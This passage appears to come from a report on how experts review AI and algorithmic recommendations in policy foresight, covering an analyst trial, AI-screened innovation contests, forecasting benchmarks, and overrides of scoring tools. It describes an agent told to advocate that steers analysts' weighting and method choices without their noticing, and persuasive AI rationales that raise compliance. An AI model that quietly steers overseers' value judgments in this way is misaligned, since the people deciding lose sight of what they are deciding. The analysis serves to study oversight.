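The agent seemed to have much less influence on the recommendation itself. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if their agent favoured it, with a margin of error of roughly zero to 35 points implied by the p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such trials, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

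Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, for example ending the service after finding a gain well above the board's threshold. The agent's preference raised the chance of such a recommendation by 23 percentage points, but this result was even less certain (p = 0.110).

Looking only at this last step could overstate how much control the analysts kept over the decision. The sides randomly assigned to the agent on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, without any information about the analyst. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so knowing the assignments gave correct predictions for about ten more people in 50.

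Suppose, for example, that the cooperative has 80 small farms and 20 large ones. The small farms grow 20% of its crops and gain 6% from the service, while the large farms grow 80% of its crops and gain 1%.

| Weighting | Calculation | Average gain | Recommendation with a 3–4% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each farm equally | 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% | 5% | Extend the service |
| By production | 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% | 2% | End the service |

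Both calculations are correct. If the agent persuades an analyst to weight every farm equally, she gets 5%, and by the board's threshold, the service should be extended. She could still recommend ending it, but she would have to argue against her own figure. The agent might advise her to end it, and she might refuse because of the 5%. A log would record this as an override, and she would probably remember it as proof of her independence, although the agent had chosen the weighting that produced the number.

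The same thing can happen at the water ministry. A model suggests basing the demand forecast on the last ten years instead of the last thirty, leaving private wells out of the supply figures, and counting the whole region instead of the valley. The hydrologist finds each suggestion reasonable. Three weeks later, at the review gate for the final recommendation, the projected shortage is 80 million cubic metres and building the plant looks like the obvious answer. She can spend a day checking the arithmetic and find nothing wrong. KIberblick points out that reviewing only for errors can't detect this kind of influence, because none of the choices is an error.

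The 82% figure is less certain than the 86% because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and four coins can land in 16 ways, which leaves only about three analysts for each combination. Someone should repeat the test with more people before relying on the exact number. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, because the analysts mostly followed the agent on the choices that produced the estimate, and the board had told them in advance how large the estimate had to be.

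### Faster work with fewer serious errors

The agent also improved the analysts' work in ways a checker can verify. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

Only 11 analysts worked without the agent, so these percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. But the 11 chose to work without the agent, and people who make that choice may differ from the others in skill, effort, or familiarity with current tools. The comparison suggests a large benefit but doesn't show how much of it the agent caused.

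A smaller study suggests the opposite. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

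The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks, tools and definitions of a flaw. In both, people who handed more work to the agent finished faster. Whether the result was sound probably depends on how good the agent is at that task, which a foresight team can check on its own past projects.

If the lower error rate holds up, a ministry that banned the agent to keep its judgment calls independent would lose a lot of accuracy. Its analysts would choose their own weighting but might then make a coding mistake that matters more than the weighting did. It makes more sense to let the agent write the code and have people settle the few decisive choices before the agent argues for one side.

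### How much weight the trial can bear

A sample of fifty people is small but enough to detect an effect of 72 points. The result for the recommendation is much less certain, because with so few people the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 analysts had started, which weakens the protection against picking a favourable analysis afterwards. The 86% is a simple count, so the choice of analysis probably didn't produce it. The late registration matters more for results near the border of significance, but those results went against the researchers' hypotheses.

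A more serious objection is that the agent was instructed to advocate. Most people who use an agent have not told it to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent might mention both options or do what the analyst says. The trial therefore measures the influence of an agent that pushes a preference, and everyday influence may be weaker. But an agent without these instructions still had consistent preferences. When the researchers ran one on the same task, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An analyst who asked it to do the analysis would have received those preferences by default.

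The analysts also knew the methods but not the subject. They had no history with Greenfields, the data were synthetic, and just under a third had at most two years of experience in analytics. A hydrologist who has worked in a valley for fifteen years will have firmer views on whether to count private wells. Professionals can be quite unreceptive to AI on subjects they know well. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI diagnosis of a urinary tract infection persuaded 372 Danish family doctors less than an equivalent rapid test.

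Long-range foresight involves less of this familiar subject matter. The Greenfields analysts were competent in method but new to the subject, so they are reasonably comparable to a foresight generalist overseeing scenarios on water one month and pensions the next.

### Whether following a defensible suggestion is a fault

Both options were defensible at every step, so an analyst who accepted the agent's suggestion produced defensible work. People often accept reasonable proposals from colleagues, and few would call that a failure of oversight. An analyst with an hour for the task might sensibly focus on decisions she could get wrong.

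This defence works better for some of the four choices than for others. The comparison method is a technical question, and an agent that knows the statistical literature may have good reasons for preferring one. In normal use, its preference is some evidence of what specialists do, though it couldn't be in the trial, where a coin flip determined the preference. But the choice between counting each farm equally and weighting by production decides whether gains to the many small farmers or the few large ones matter more. The cooperative's board should make that choice, not the agent or the analyst. If the analyst adopts the agent's weighting without noticing that it is a choice, the board won't know there was a decision to make.

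Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the company's summary of the trial, describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. A minister who reads "reviewed by experts" assumes the same. The phrase misleads her if the expert did not make those decisions, even if they were all reasonable.

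A second concern arises only when many people use the same model. Fifty analysts working alone will disagree about weighting and methods, and a decision-maker can see from their disagreement how much the answer depends on those choices. If their agents all prefer the same five options, the reports will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation. According to IT之家, the researchers call this a false consensus and worry about it in AI safety research in particular.

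Human analysts' own attitudes can affect their judgment calls, so their results are not a neutral standard. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis found that the researchers' attitudes to immigration explained much of the variation in their results, through choices such as which countries and survey years to include. Telling two AI agents to hold an anti-immigration belief did not shift their results in this way. One agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

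An agent may therefore protect a study from its analyst's politics. But human teams have different biases, and a reader who sees all their results can see how much they vary, whereas an agent has the same biases wherever people use it. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a single estimate, but it is a poor one for foresight, which aims to keep several plausible futures in view. If the water ministry and the farmers' union each commission a study and both consultancies use the same model, the two reports may rest on the same unexamined choice about private wells, and the ministry will take their agreement as a reason not to investigate further.

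### Screening innovations with and without written reasons

The Greenfields agent both favoured an option and argued for it, so the trial can't show how much the arguments added. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on early-stage innovations that varied whether the AI gave arguments. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a platform that runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on global health equity. Of these evaluators, 72 were experts, meaning people already connected with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 were community volunteers.

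The task resembles the first pass of a horizon scan. Evaluators decided whether each application was good enough for the next round. They could check some criteria against the application, but others called for personal judgment. Nobody knows at this stage which projects will succeed, and their quality is hard to measure even afterwards.

The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions:

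- no AI
- a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, with the criteria it failed
- the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale

Evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Including a rationale made no significant difference to whether evaluators followed a recommendation when GPT-4 favored a pass or objected on checkable grounds. When it objected on subjective grounds, evaluators followed its recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it included a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

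This pattern makes sense because an evaluator can check the application for a working prototype, but she can't look up whether an idea is "innovative enough", so she relies more on a fluent rationale. The rationale is also weak evidence of how GPT-4 reached its verdict. Lane and colleagues caution that the model generates both the verdict and the rationale through the same text-generation process, so the rationale is a plausible story to go with the verdict.

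The later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions, or about 13 per evaluator. Evaluators who saw the AI's advice were 19% more likely to match it, especially when it recommended rejection. They tended to follow a rationale that was persuasive and consistent across the criteria, which suggests they took a coherent story as a sign that the judgment was correct.

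Both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. The rationale increased compliance but did not improve decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which uses the verdicts of four experts as the benchmark, reports a less favourable result for explanations. Recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the experts, and adding a rationale removed the improvement. With a rationale, evaluators let through fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have kept.

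The four experts' verdicts are a standard of comparison, but they aren't necessarily correct. The experts may undervalue the same odd proposals that GPT-4 does, in which case the true loss would be larger than the measured one. Lane and colleagues warn that written rationales may lead evaluators to reject such unconventional ideas with high potential.

In the earlier version, mouse-tracking data showed that evaluators who clicked more on GPT-4's checkable objections overrode them more often, especially when they had a rationale to examine. This is encouraging if closer reading exposed flaws in the objections, but evaluators who already liked an entry may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to save it, so the overrides did not necessarily correct the AI.

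An AI can also reach the same verdict as human reviewers for bad reasons. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the platform's own account of AI screening, looked at entries that both the AI and human reviewers rejected. In 53% of these cases, the human reviewers thought at least one of the AI's reasons was wrong, most often about how well the idea fitted the competition or how it used technology. An agreement rate would count all of these cases as successes. Still, the platform found that entries the AI rated more likely to pass generally got better human scores in the next round.

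A newer model than GPT-4 would probably give fewer wrong reasons, but it would also write more persuasive ones, and the experiment suggests that persuasiveness is part of the problem. Rejecting too much may be tolerable in a competition with thousands of entries and little money, since plenty of good entries remain. It is more harmful in a horizon scan. If a model labels 300 of the water ministry's 400 summaries "not relevant" and explains each verdict in two sensible sentences, the hydrologist will find it easy to agree, even about the strange report from a neighbouring country's river authority.

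## The scored record of experts adjusting forecasts

If an expert raises a model's forecast of next summer's water demand, a ministry can find out by autumn whether she improved it, as long as it saves both figures and compares them with actual demand. In a foresight project, only probabilities and quantities with a date attached can be checked this way. Companies and forecasting tournaments have done this for many thousands of forecasts.

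### Scoring a changed probability

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the ministry will have to restrict irrigation next summer, and the hydrologist raises it to 85%. If the true chance is 70%, she has made the forecast worse.

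| | Score if it happens (70% of the time) | Score if it doesn't (30%) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Expert, 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.2325 |

For any forecast p and true chance q,

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can remove the first term, because the event is uncertain. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by stating a figure she doesn't believe.

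Suppose the hydrologist knows that a pumping station will close for repairs all summer, which no published source mentions. The closure raises the true chance to 90%. The model's expected score is then 0.13 and hers is 0.0925, so her change improves the score even though 85% is still too low. Moving from 70% to 85% improves the expected score whenever the true chance is above 77.5%, the halfway point, so her private knowledge has to justify more than half of the change she makes.

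A single outcome can't show which of these cases applied. If the true chance was 70%, her unjustified change will still get the better score 70% of the time, so an expert could repeat the mistake for years and remember mostly successes. The average loss is only 0.0225 per forecast, and the results vary so much that the ministry would need about 140 independent forecasts like this one before the loss typically stood out from chance.

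### Demand planners who overrule the software

Companies that forecast product demand use a process much like a review gate, in which software extrapolates past sales and then staff from sales, marketing and production meet to review the figures and change some of them. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

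*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) is an earlier, more detailed version of the research. It covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products at a retailer and at manufacturers of medicines, food and household goods. The manufacturers forecast monthly and changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The retailer forecast weekly and changed 14% in one product group and 8% in the other. The average errors below are percentages of actual sales and exclude the most extreme cases.

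| | Software's error | Error after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |

At the manufacturers, the median error of the raised forecasts fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. A typical increase therefore helped a little, and the harm came from a minority of very bad ones. At the retailer, the median error doubled as well.

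Optimism seems to explain most of this. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, sales came in below the software's original figure about half the time, so the change went in the wrong direction. Only 21% of their downward changes went in the wrong direction. Their smaller upward changes went in the right direction just 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The size of a change probably indicates how much the planner knew. Planners make big changes when they have heard about something like a big promotion, and small ones when they merely feel that a figure looks low. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, they kept doing so even though a display showed that the changes were making their forecasts less accurate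 and losing them money. Changes based on a real event that the software couldn't account for were likely to help, as with the hydrologist's pumping station.

Quick feedback didn't stop the manufacturers' planners from adjusting forecasts in the wrong direction. They learned the result within weeks, far sooner than anyone does in long-range foresight. Yet after a wrong-direction adjustment, they got the direction of their next one wrong 33% of the time, about the same as their overall rate of 32%.

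The software was also fairly easy to improve on. At the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure would have been more accurate than the software or the planners. Some of the successful changes may therefore have corrected errors that a better model would not have made.

The bias towards optimism is likely to carry over to government. In an older study that Fildes and colleagues mention, 92% of forecasters at a multinational thought office politics influenced their forecasts. A ministry that wants a desalination plant has a reason to prefer high forecasts of water demand. The ministry could log the direction of every change its experts make and score the increases separately.

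### Language models and the best human forecasters

Today's language models are much harder to improve on than that software. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions. It hides the professionals' answers so the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series.

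| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year and then nearly matched the professionals. If the two teams were equally good, about 94% of such tournaments would show a difference at least as large as the summer one, though this doesn't prove that they are equal. The spring result, from 99 questions, is compatible with anything from a moderate lead for the professionals to a small lead for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

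ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been unusually accurate over many questions. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best models were 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters, or about a year of progress, and projected that they would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from the institute, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

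Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes this. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the institute compares improving models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where a model benefits from access to data. It also quotes a superforecaster who argues that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. The company has a commercial interest, but its objections are reasonable. The institute warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

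*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model can find a betting market's probability online and repeat it, which makes comparing the model with the market circular. Good performance on such questions is weak evidence of how well the model would do on questions nobody has bet on, which include most of a water ministry's. Metaculus reduces this risk by hiding the professionals' answers, and it compares forecasts made on the same questions at the same time. Its results also point to near-parity, which makes the ForecastBench finding more credible.

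These are mostly specialised systems that search for news, run several models and combine the answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, so a foresight team that uses an ordinary chatbot can expect somewhat worse forecasts. But the team's experts are also unlikely to be as accurate as superforecasters, whom the tournaments and benchmarks chose for their accuracy. An expert who changes the chatbot's figures without private knowledge will probably make them worse.

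### Forecasters who use a model

Early trials mostly tested whether AI helps people forecast, leaving open whether people improve the AI's forecasts. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave forecasters one of two assistants. One gave careful advice in the style of a superforecaster, and the other was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). Pérez-Ortiz puts the gain in accuracy from AI assistance at 23%. Even the overconfident assistant helped, but the trial doesn't isolate the reason, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. People may have benefited from the advice or from having to discuss the question.

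By contrast, *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives in which those who consulted ChatGPT made worse predictions than those who talked to their peers. Replacing a discussion among colleagues with a chatbot may therefore make an organisation's forecasts less accurate, even if the chatbot would have helped someone working alone. Both experiments used models that are now old.

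*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compares the scores of models alone, people alone and people with a model on the same pool of questions. The 77 participants, students and other adults in California, worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market, and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming afterwards sorted the people with a model into three groups by how they had used it.

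| Forecaster | Number | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market price | | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone | 4 | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The last group scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Ming calls these people the classic human in the loop, but an expert at a review gate checks the model's answer. According to Ming's notes, these people instead used the model to firm up what they already thought.

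The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people without AI but far worse than the models alone. As a group, they would have done better by submitting the models' forecasts unchanged. The nine successful users were the exception. They tended to explore what might intervene or what the market was missing, and left the data to the model. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take other people's perspectives.

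This was a pilot, and its results need repeating before anyone selects reviewers by personality test. Nine people in teams of three may represent very few separate discussions. People who already understood the questions well may also have found it easier to argue with the model, so arguing may not have made them more accurate. Oddly, people who mostly adopted the model's answers scored almost twice as badly as the models. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible for a squared distance and suggests an error in the data.

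### Averaging instead of revising

A ministry can also have the expert write down her own probability before she sees the model's, and then take the average. For any outcome,

score of the average = average of the two scores − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4

If the expert's forecast is 60%, the model's is 30% and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.325. The combined forecast of 45% scores 0.3025, which is better by 0.3²/4, or 0.0225. The improvement is the same if the event doesn't happen.

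If the expert and the model are equally accurate over many questions, averaging their forecasts is guaranteed to beat both unless they always agree. Revising a forecast carries no such guarantee. With a typical disagreement of 20 points, averaging improves the score by 0.01, which equals about seven months of AI progress at the rate the Forecasting Research Institute measured.

Averaging two forecasters' predictions is less likely to beat the better forecaster when the other is much worse. The average does better only if the mean squared difference between their predictions is more than twice the gap between their scores. In Ming's pilot, people without AI scored 0.092 worse than the models, so their predictions would have had to differ from the models' by about 43 percentage points on a typical question for the average to beat the models alone.

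Averaging also limits how far an expert can move the forecast, for better or worse. When the hydrologist raised 70% to 85% for no good reason, she added 0.0225 to the expected score. Averaging her figure with the model's would have added only about 0.006, a quarter as much. If she knows about the pumping station and correctly says 90%, the average of 80% has an expected score of 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the model and 0.09 for her, so the ministry keeps three-quarters of the benefit. But anchoring would undo this. If the model's 30% pulls her estimate from 60% down to 35%, the average will be 32.5% and reflect little of what she knows.

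Real tests of combining forecasts have been less encouraging than the arithmetic. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) scored people and 20 language models in a forecasting tournament on new ventures. Combining the best person with the best model produced a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model alone. Every larger group, including all the models and people together, also did worse than the best model. However, the best model was identified only after the results were in. A ministry would have to choose a model beforehand, and using an average protects it against choosing a poor one.

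The benefit of combining also depends on whether people and models make different mistakes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied a decision-maker who knows how good her own forecasts are but is unsure about the AI's. Combining the two guarantees her a gain if their errors tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires a more informative AI, a less accurate person, or both.

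Human forecasters and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, erred in the same direction. Across 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, the correlation between their errors was 0.96, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Cautiously combining the human and GPT-5 forecasts gave a squared error of 0.154, the same as correcting the human forecasts for their usual biases without using GPT-5. When Byun and Wilder told the model to reason as a contrarian, the correlation fell to 0.50, but the squared error of the combined forecasts fell only to 0.153.

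Part of the 0.96 correlation is unavoidable. If an event has a 50% chance and everyone says so, everyone will miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction, whatever happens. The raw errors are also strangely large, at 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5. If these are ordinary Brier scores, both did far worse than someone who always says 50%, so the correlation needs confirming with other data. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining the predictions reduced the error by about 3%.

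*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a weaker forecaster can improve a combined forecast more than a stronger one if her errors are unrelated to those of the other forecasters. An expert with local knowledge is more likely to make such unrelated errors. Running the model several times is an easier way to improve the forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one such system, found that averaging even a few independent runs beats a single run. A fair test of an expert should therefore measure whether she improves on that average.

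Neither Ming nor Csaszar and colleagues compared all four options: the model alone, the expert alone, the expert revising the model's forecast, and a simple average of the two forecasts. Ming didn't score an average, and the venture tournament combined separate predictions without letting anyone revise a model's. A foresight unit could run the comparison itself by saving only two forecasts from the expert, one made before she sees the model's and one made after.

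### What tournament questions leave out

Tournament questions have clear answers that arrive soon. Typical ones in Metaculus's spring tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Foresight questions cover much longer periods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay, asked two specialised AI systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. One of the systems took five minutes and cost $8. The three forecasts are close, but all could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody can score them until 2040.

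The same essay shows how hard it is to judge an override on such questions. The two systems put the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. The author's political allies had committed much of their money and effort to that goal. He rejected the figures because he thought the systems weren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He may be right, but an expert attached to a policy could give the same reason for dismissing any forecast she dislikes, and the tournament record offers no way to tell the two cases apart.

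Ministries also tend to ask *conditional* questions, such as how much water farms would use if the price rose by half. Only the option the ministry chooses will ever have an outcome. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The specialists he spoke to in November 2026 still considered models worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

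Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments usually build desalination plants when a drought is already on its way. A model could then correctly predict that shortages are more likely if the ministry builds a plant, even though the plant would reduce them. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether models can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, which they can't do with a real drought.

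The Brier score also gives every question the same weight. If a forecaster gives each of twenty unlikely events a 5% chance and one happens, the average score is an excellent 0.0475, even if that event is the collapse of a water treaty that the country had done nothing to prepare for. Alexander argues that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it did. One miss at 5% is unsurprising, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that methods that work well on ordinary questions can fail when a field changes quickly, which is largely what foresight teams exist to prepare for.

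In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. An expert can help with this and with choosing the questions, but her Brier score measures neither contribution. If the water ministry asks twenty questions about rainfall and none about the neighbouring country's plans for the river, both the model and the hydrologist can earn excellent scores.

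## Overrides in deployed public systems and the legal test of a real review

Job centres, courts, police forces and child-protection agencies have used scoring systems for years, and their records show how officials respond to recommendations in their daily work. These officials have managers, backlogs and responsibility for real people, which participants in experiments usually lack. However, most of the systems are predictive tools that score one person from that person's data and don't produce scenarios or policy options. The records are therefore better evidence of how an institution affects its reviewers than of how well experts review a foresight report.

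### What an agency's records can show

An agency that stores each recommendation and decision can calculate how often officials depart from the tool's advice, and it can sometimes trace what happened afterwards to the person affected. But these records don't show whether an official considered a recommendation before agreeing with it.

The override rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate. If officials change a share *r* of the recommendations and the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, then

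catch rate ≤ r/e

If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and officials change 2% of its recommendations, they catch at most a fifth of its errors, and fewer if any change is mistaken.

It is harder to find out whether the changes were correct, because it is often impossible to observe what would have happened without the override. A judge who detains a defendant against a tool's advice never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom eight fail to return. Nobody can tell from this how the other 20 would have behaved.

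If the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, researchers can estimate how many detained defendants would have failed to return. Suppose a lenient judge with similar defendants releases all 100, and 14 fail to return. The strict judge released 80, of whom eight (10%) failed to return, so her 20 detainees probably included about six (30%) who would have done the same. In that case, her overrides picked out riskier people. If only ten of the lenient judge's defendants fail to return, the strict judge's detainees were probably no riskier than the people she released. Researchers cannot make this comparison for a water ministry that rejects the desalination plant.

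### Job centres in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they could get. Counsellors could change the category, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), published by the digital rights group Panoptykon. If the algorithm put one person in ten in the wrong category, counsellors would have corrected at most 6% of its errors.

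The rate alone doesn't prove that the counsellors were careless, because a nearly perfect algorithm would need few corrections. Their working conditions give more reason to doubt their reviews. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in its guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), that they had too much work, too little training and no clear rules on when to override. The software presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

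A laboratory experiment would not capture this last cause, because its participants have no manager to worry about. Some of the Polish counsellors may have known that a category was wrong and left it unchanged, and training to resist automation bias would not have helped those counsellors.

It is unknown whether the few overrides improved anyone's chances of finding work. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had left the profiling rules to a ministerial regulation instead of setting them in a statute. The government then abolished the scheme.

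Spanish police officers somewhat more often override VioGén, a tool that rates the danger a woman faces from a violent partner. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) found that they kept its rating in about 95% of cases. If we again assume that one rating in ten is wrong, the officers could have caught up to half of the errors. That leaves room for a useful review, whereas the Polish rate leaves almost none.

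Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar problem with incentives. It compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices instead of their accuracy.

### Judges who often ignore the score

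Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, often departed from the recommendations that came with risk scores. A 2011 law required them to consider a score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that if judges had followed the recommendations, 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without having to pay. Judges released only 29% on those terms at the first bail decision, so they departed from the recommendation for at least 61 of every 100 defendants.

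The law changed how judges set bail, but the number of people released rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly. A tool's influence in its first year can therefore be a poor guide to its influence in its fifth. This matters for foresight teams because most of their pilots are recent and short.

Stevenson's figures show that judges overrode the tool but not whether they were right to. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by comparing bail judges who handled similar defendants in a large American city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and were free to reject it. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have. Most did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to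 override at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Demand planners' changes also helped most when the planners knew something the software did not.

All of these judges had the same legal authority, so authority alone did not make their overrides useful. A court system could in principle find its best judges and give only them the power to override, because it handles thousands of cases and learns many of the outcomes within months. A foresight unit with four senior experts and a scenario set for 2060 can't identify its best reviewers this way.

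Some overrides that look like mistakes occur because the reviewer has a different aim from the tool. Since 2002, judges across Virginia have received a risk score when sentencing people for certain drug and property crimes. The tool recommends alternatives to prison or jail for those least likely to reoffend. Judges followed this recommendation in fewer than half of cases. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores still influenced sentences, which became longer for high-risk defendants and shorter for low-risk ones. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

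Age is part of the explanation. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gives them high scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may have read the score carefully and agreed with it as a prediction, but departed from it because a sentence is also supposed to reflect how much the defendant is to blame.

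Anyone who counts her decision as an error assumes that preventing crime is the only goal. A ministry that scores its experts' overrides can make the same mistake. Suppose the model ranks the water ministry's options by cost, and the hydrologist moves the cheapest one down because it would ruin small farms. The recommended option now costs more, but the recommendation may still be better. The ministry needs to know what she was trying to achieve before it can judge whether she succeeded.

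### Hotline staff who noticed faulty scores

The most encouraging record comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the worker has received a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the long-term risk to the child. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

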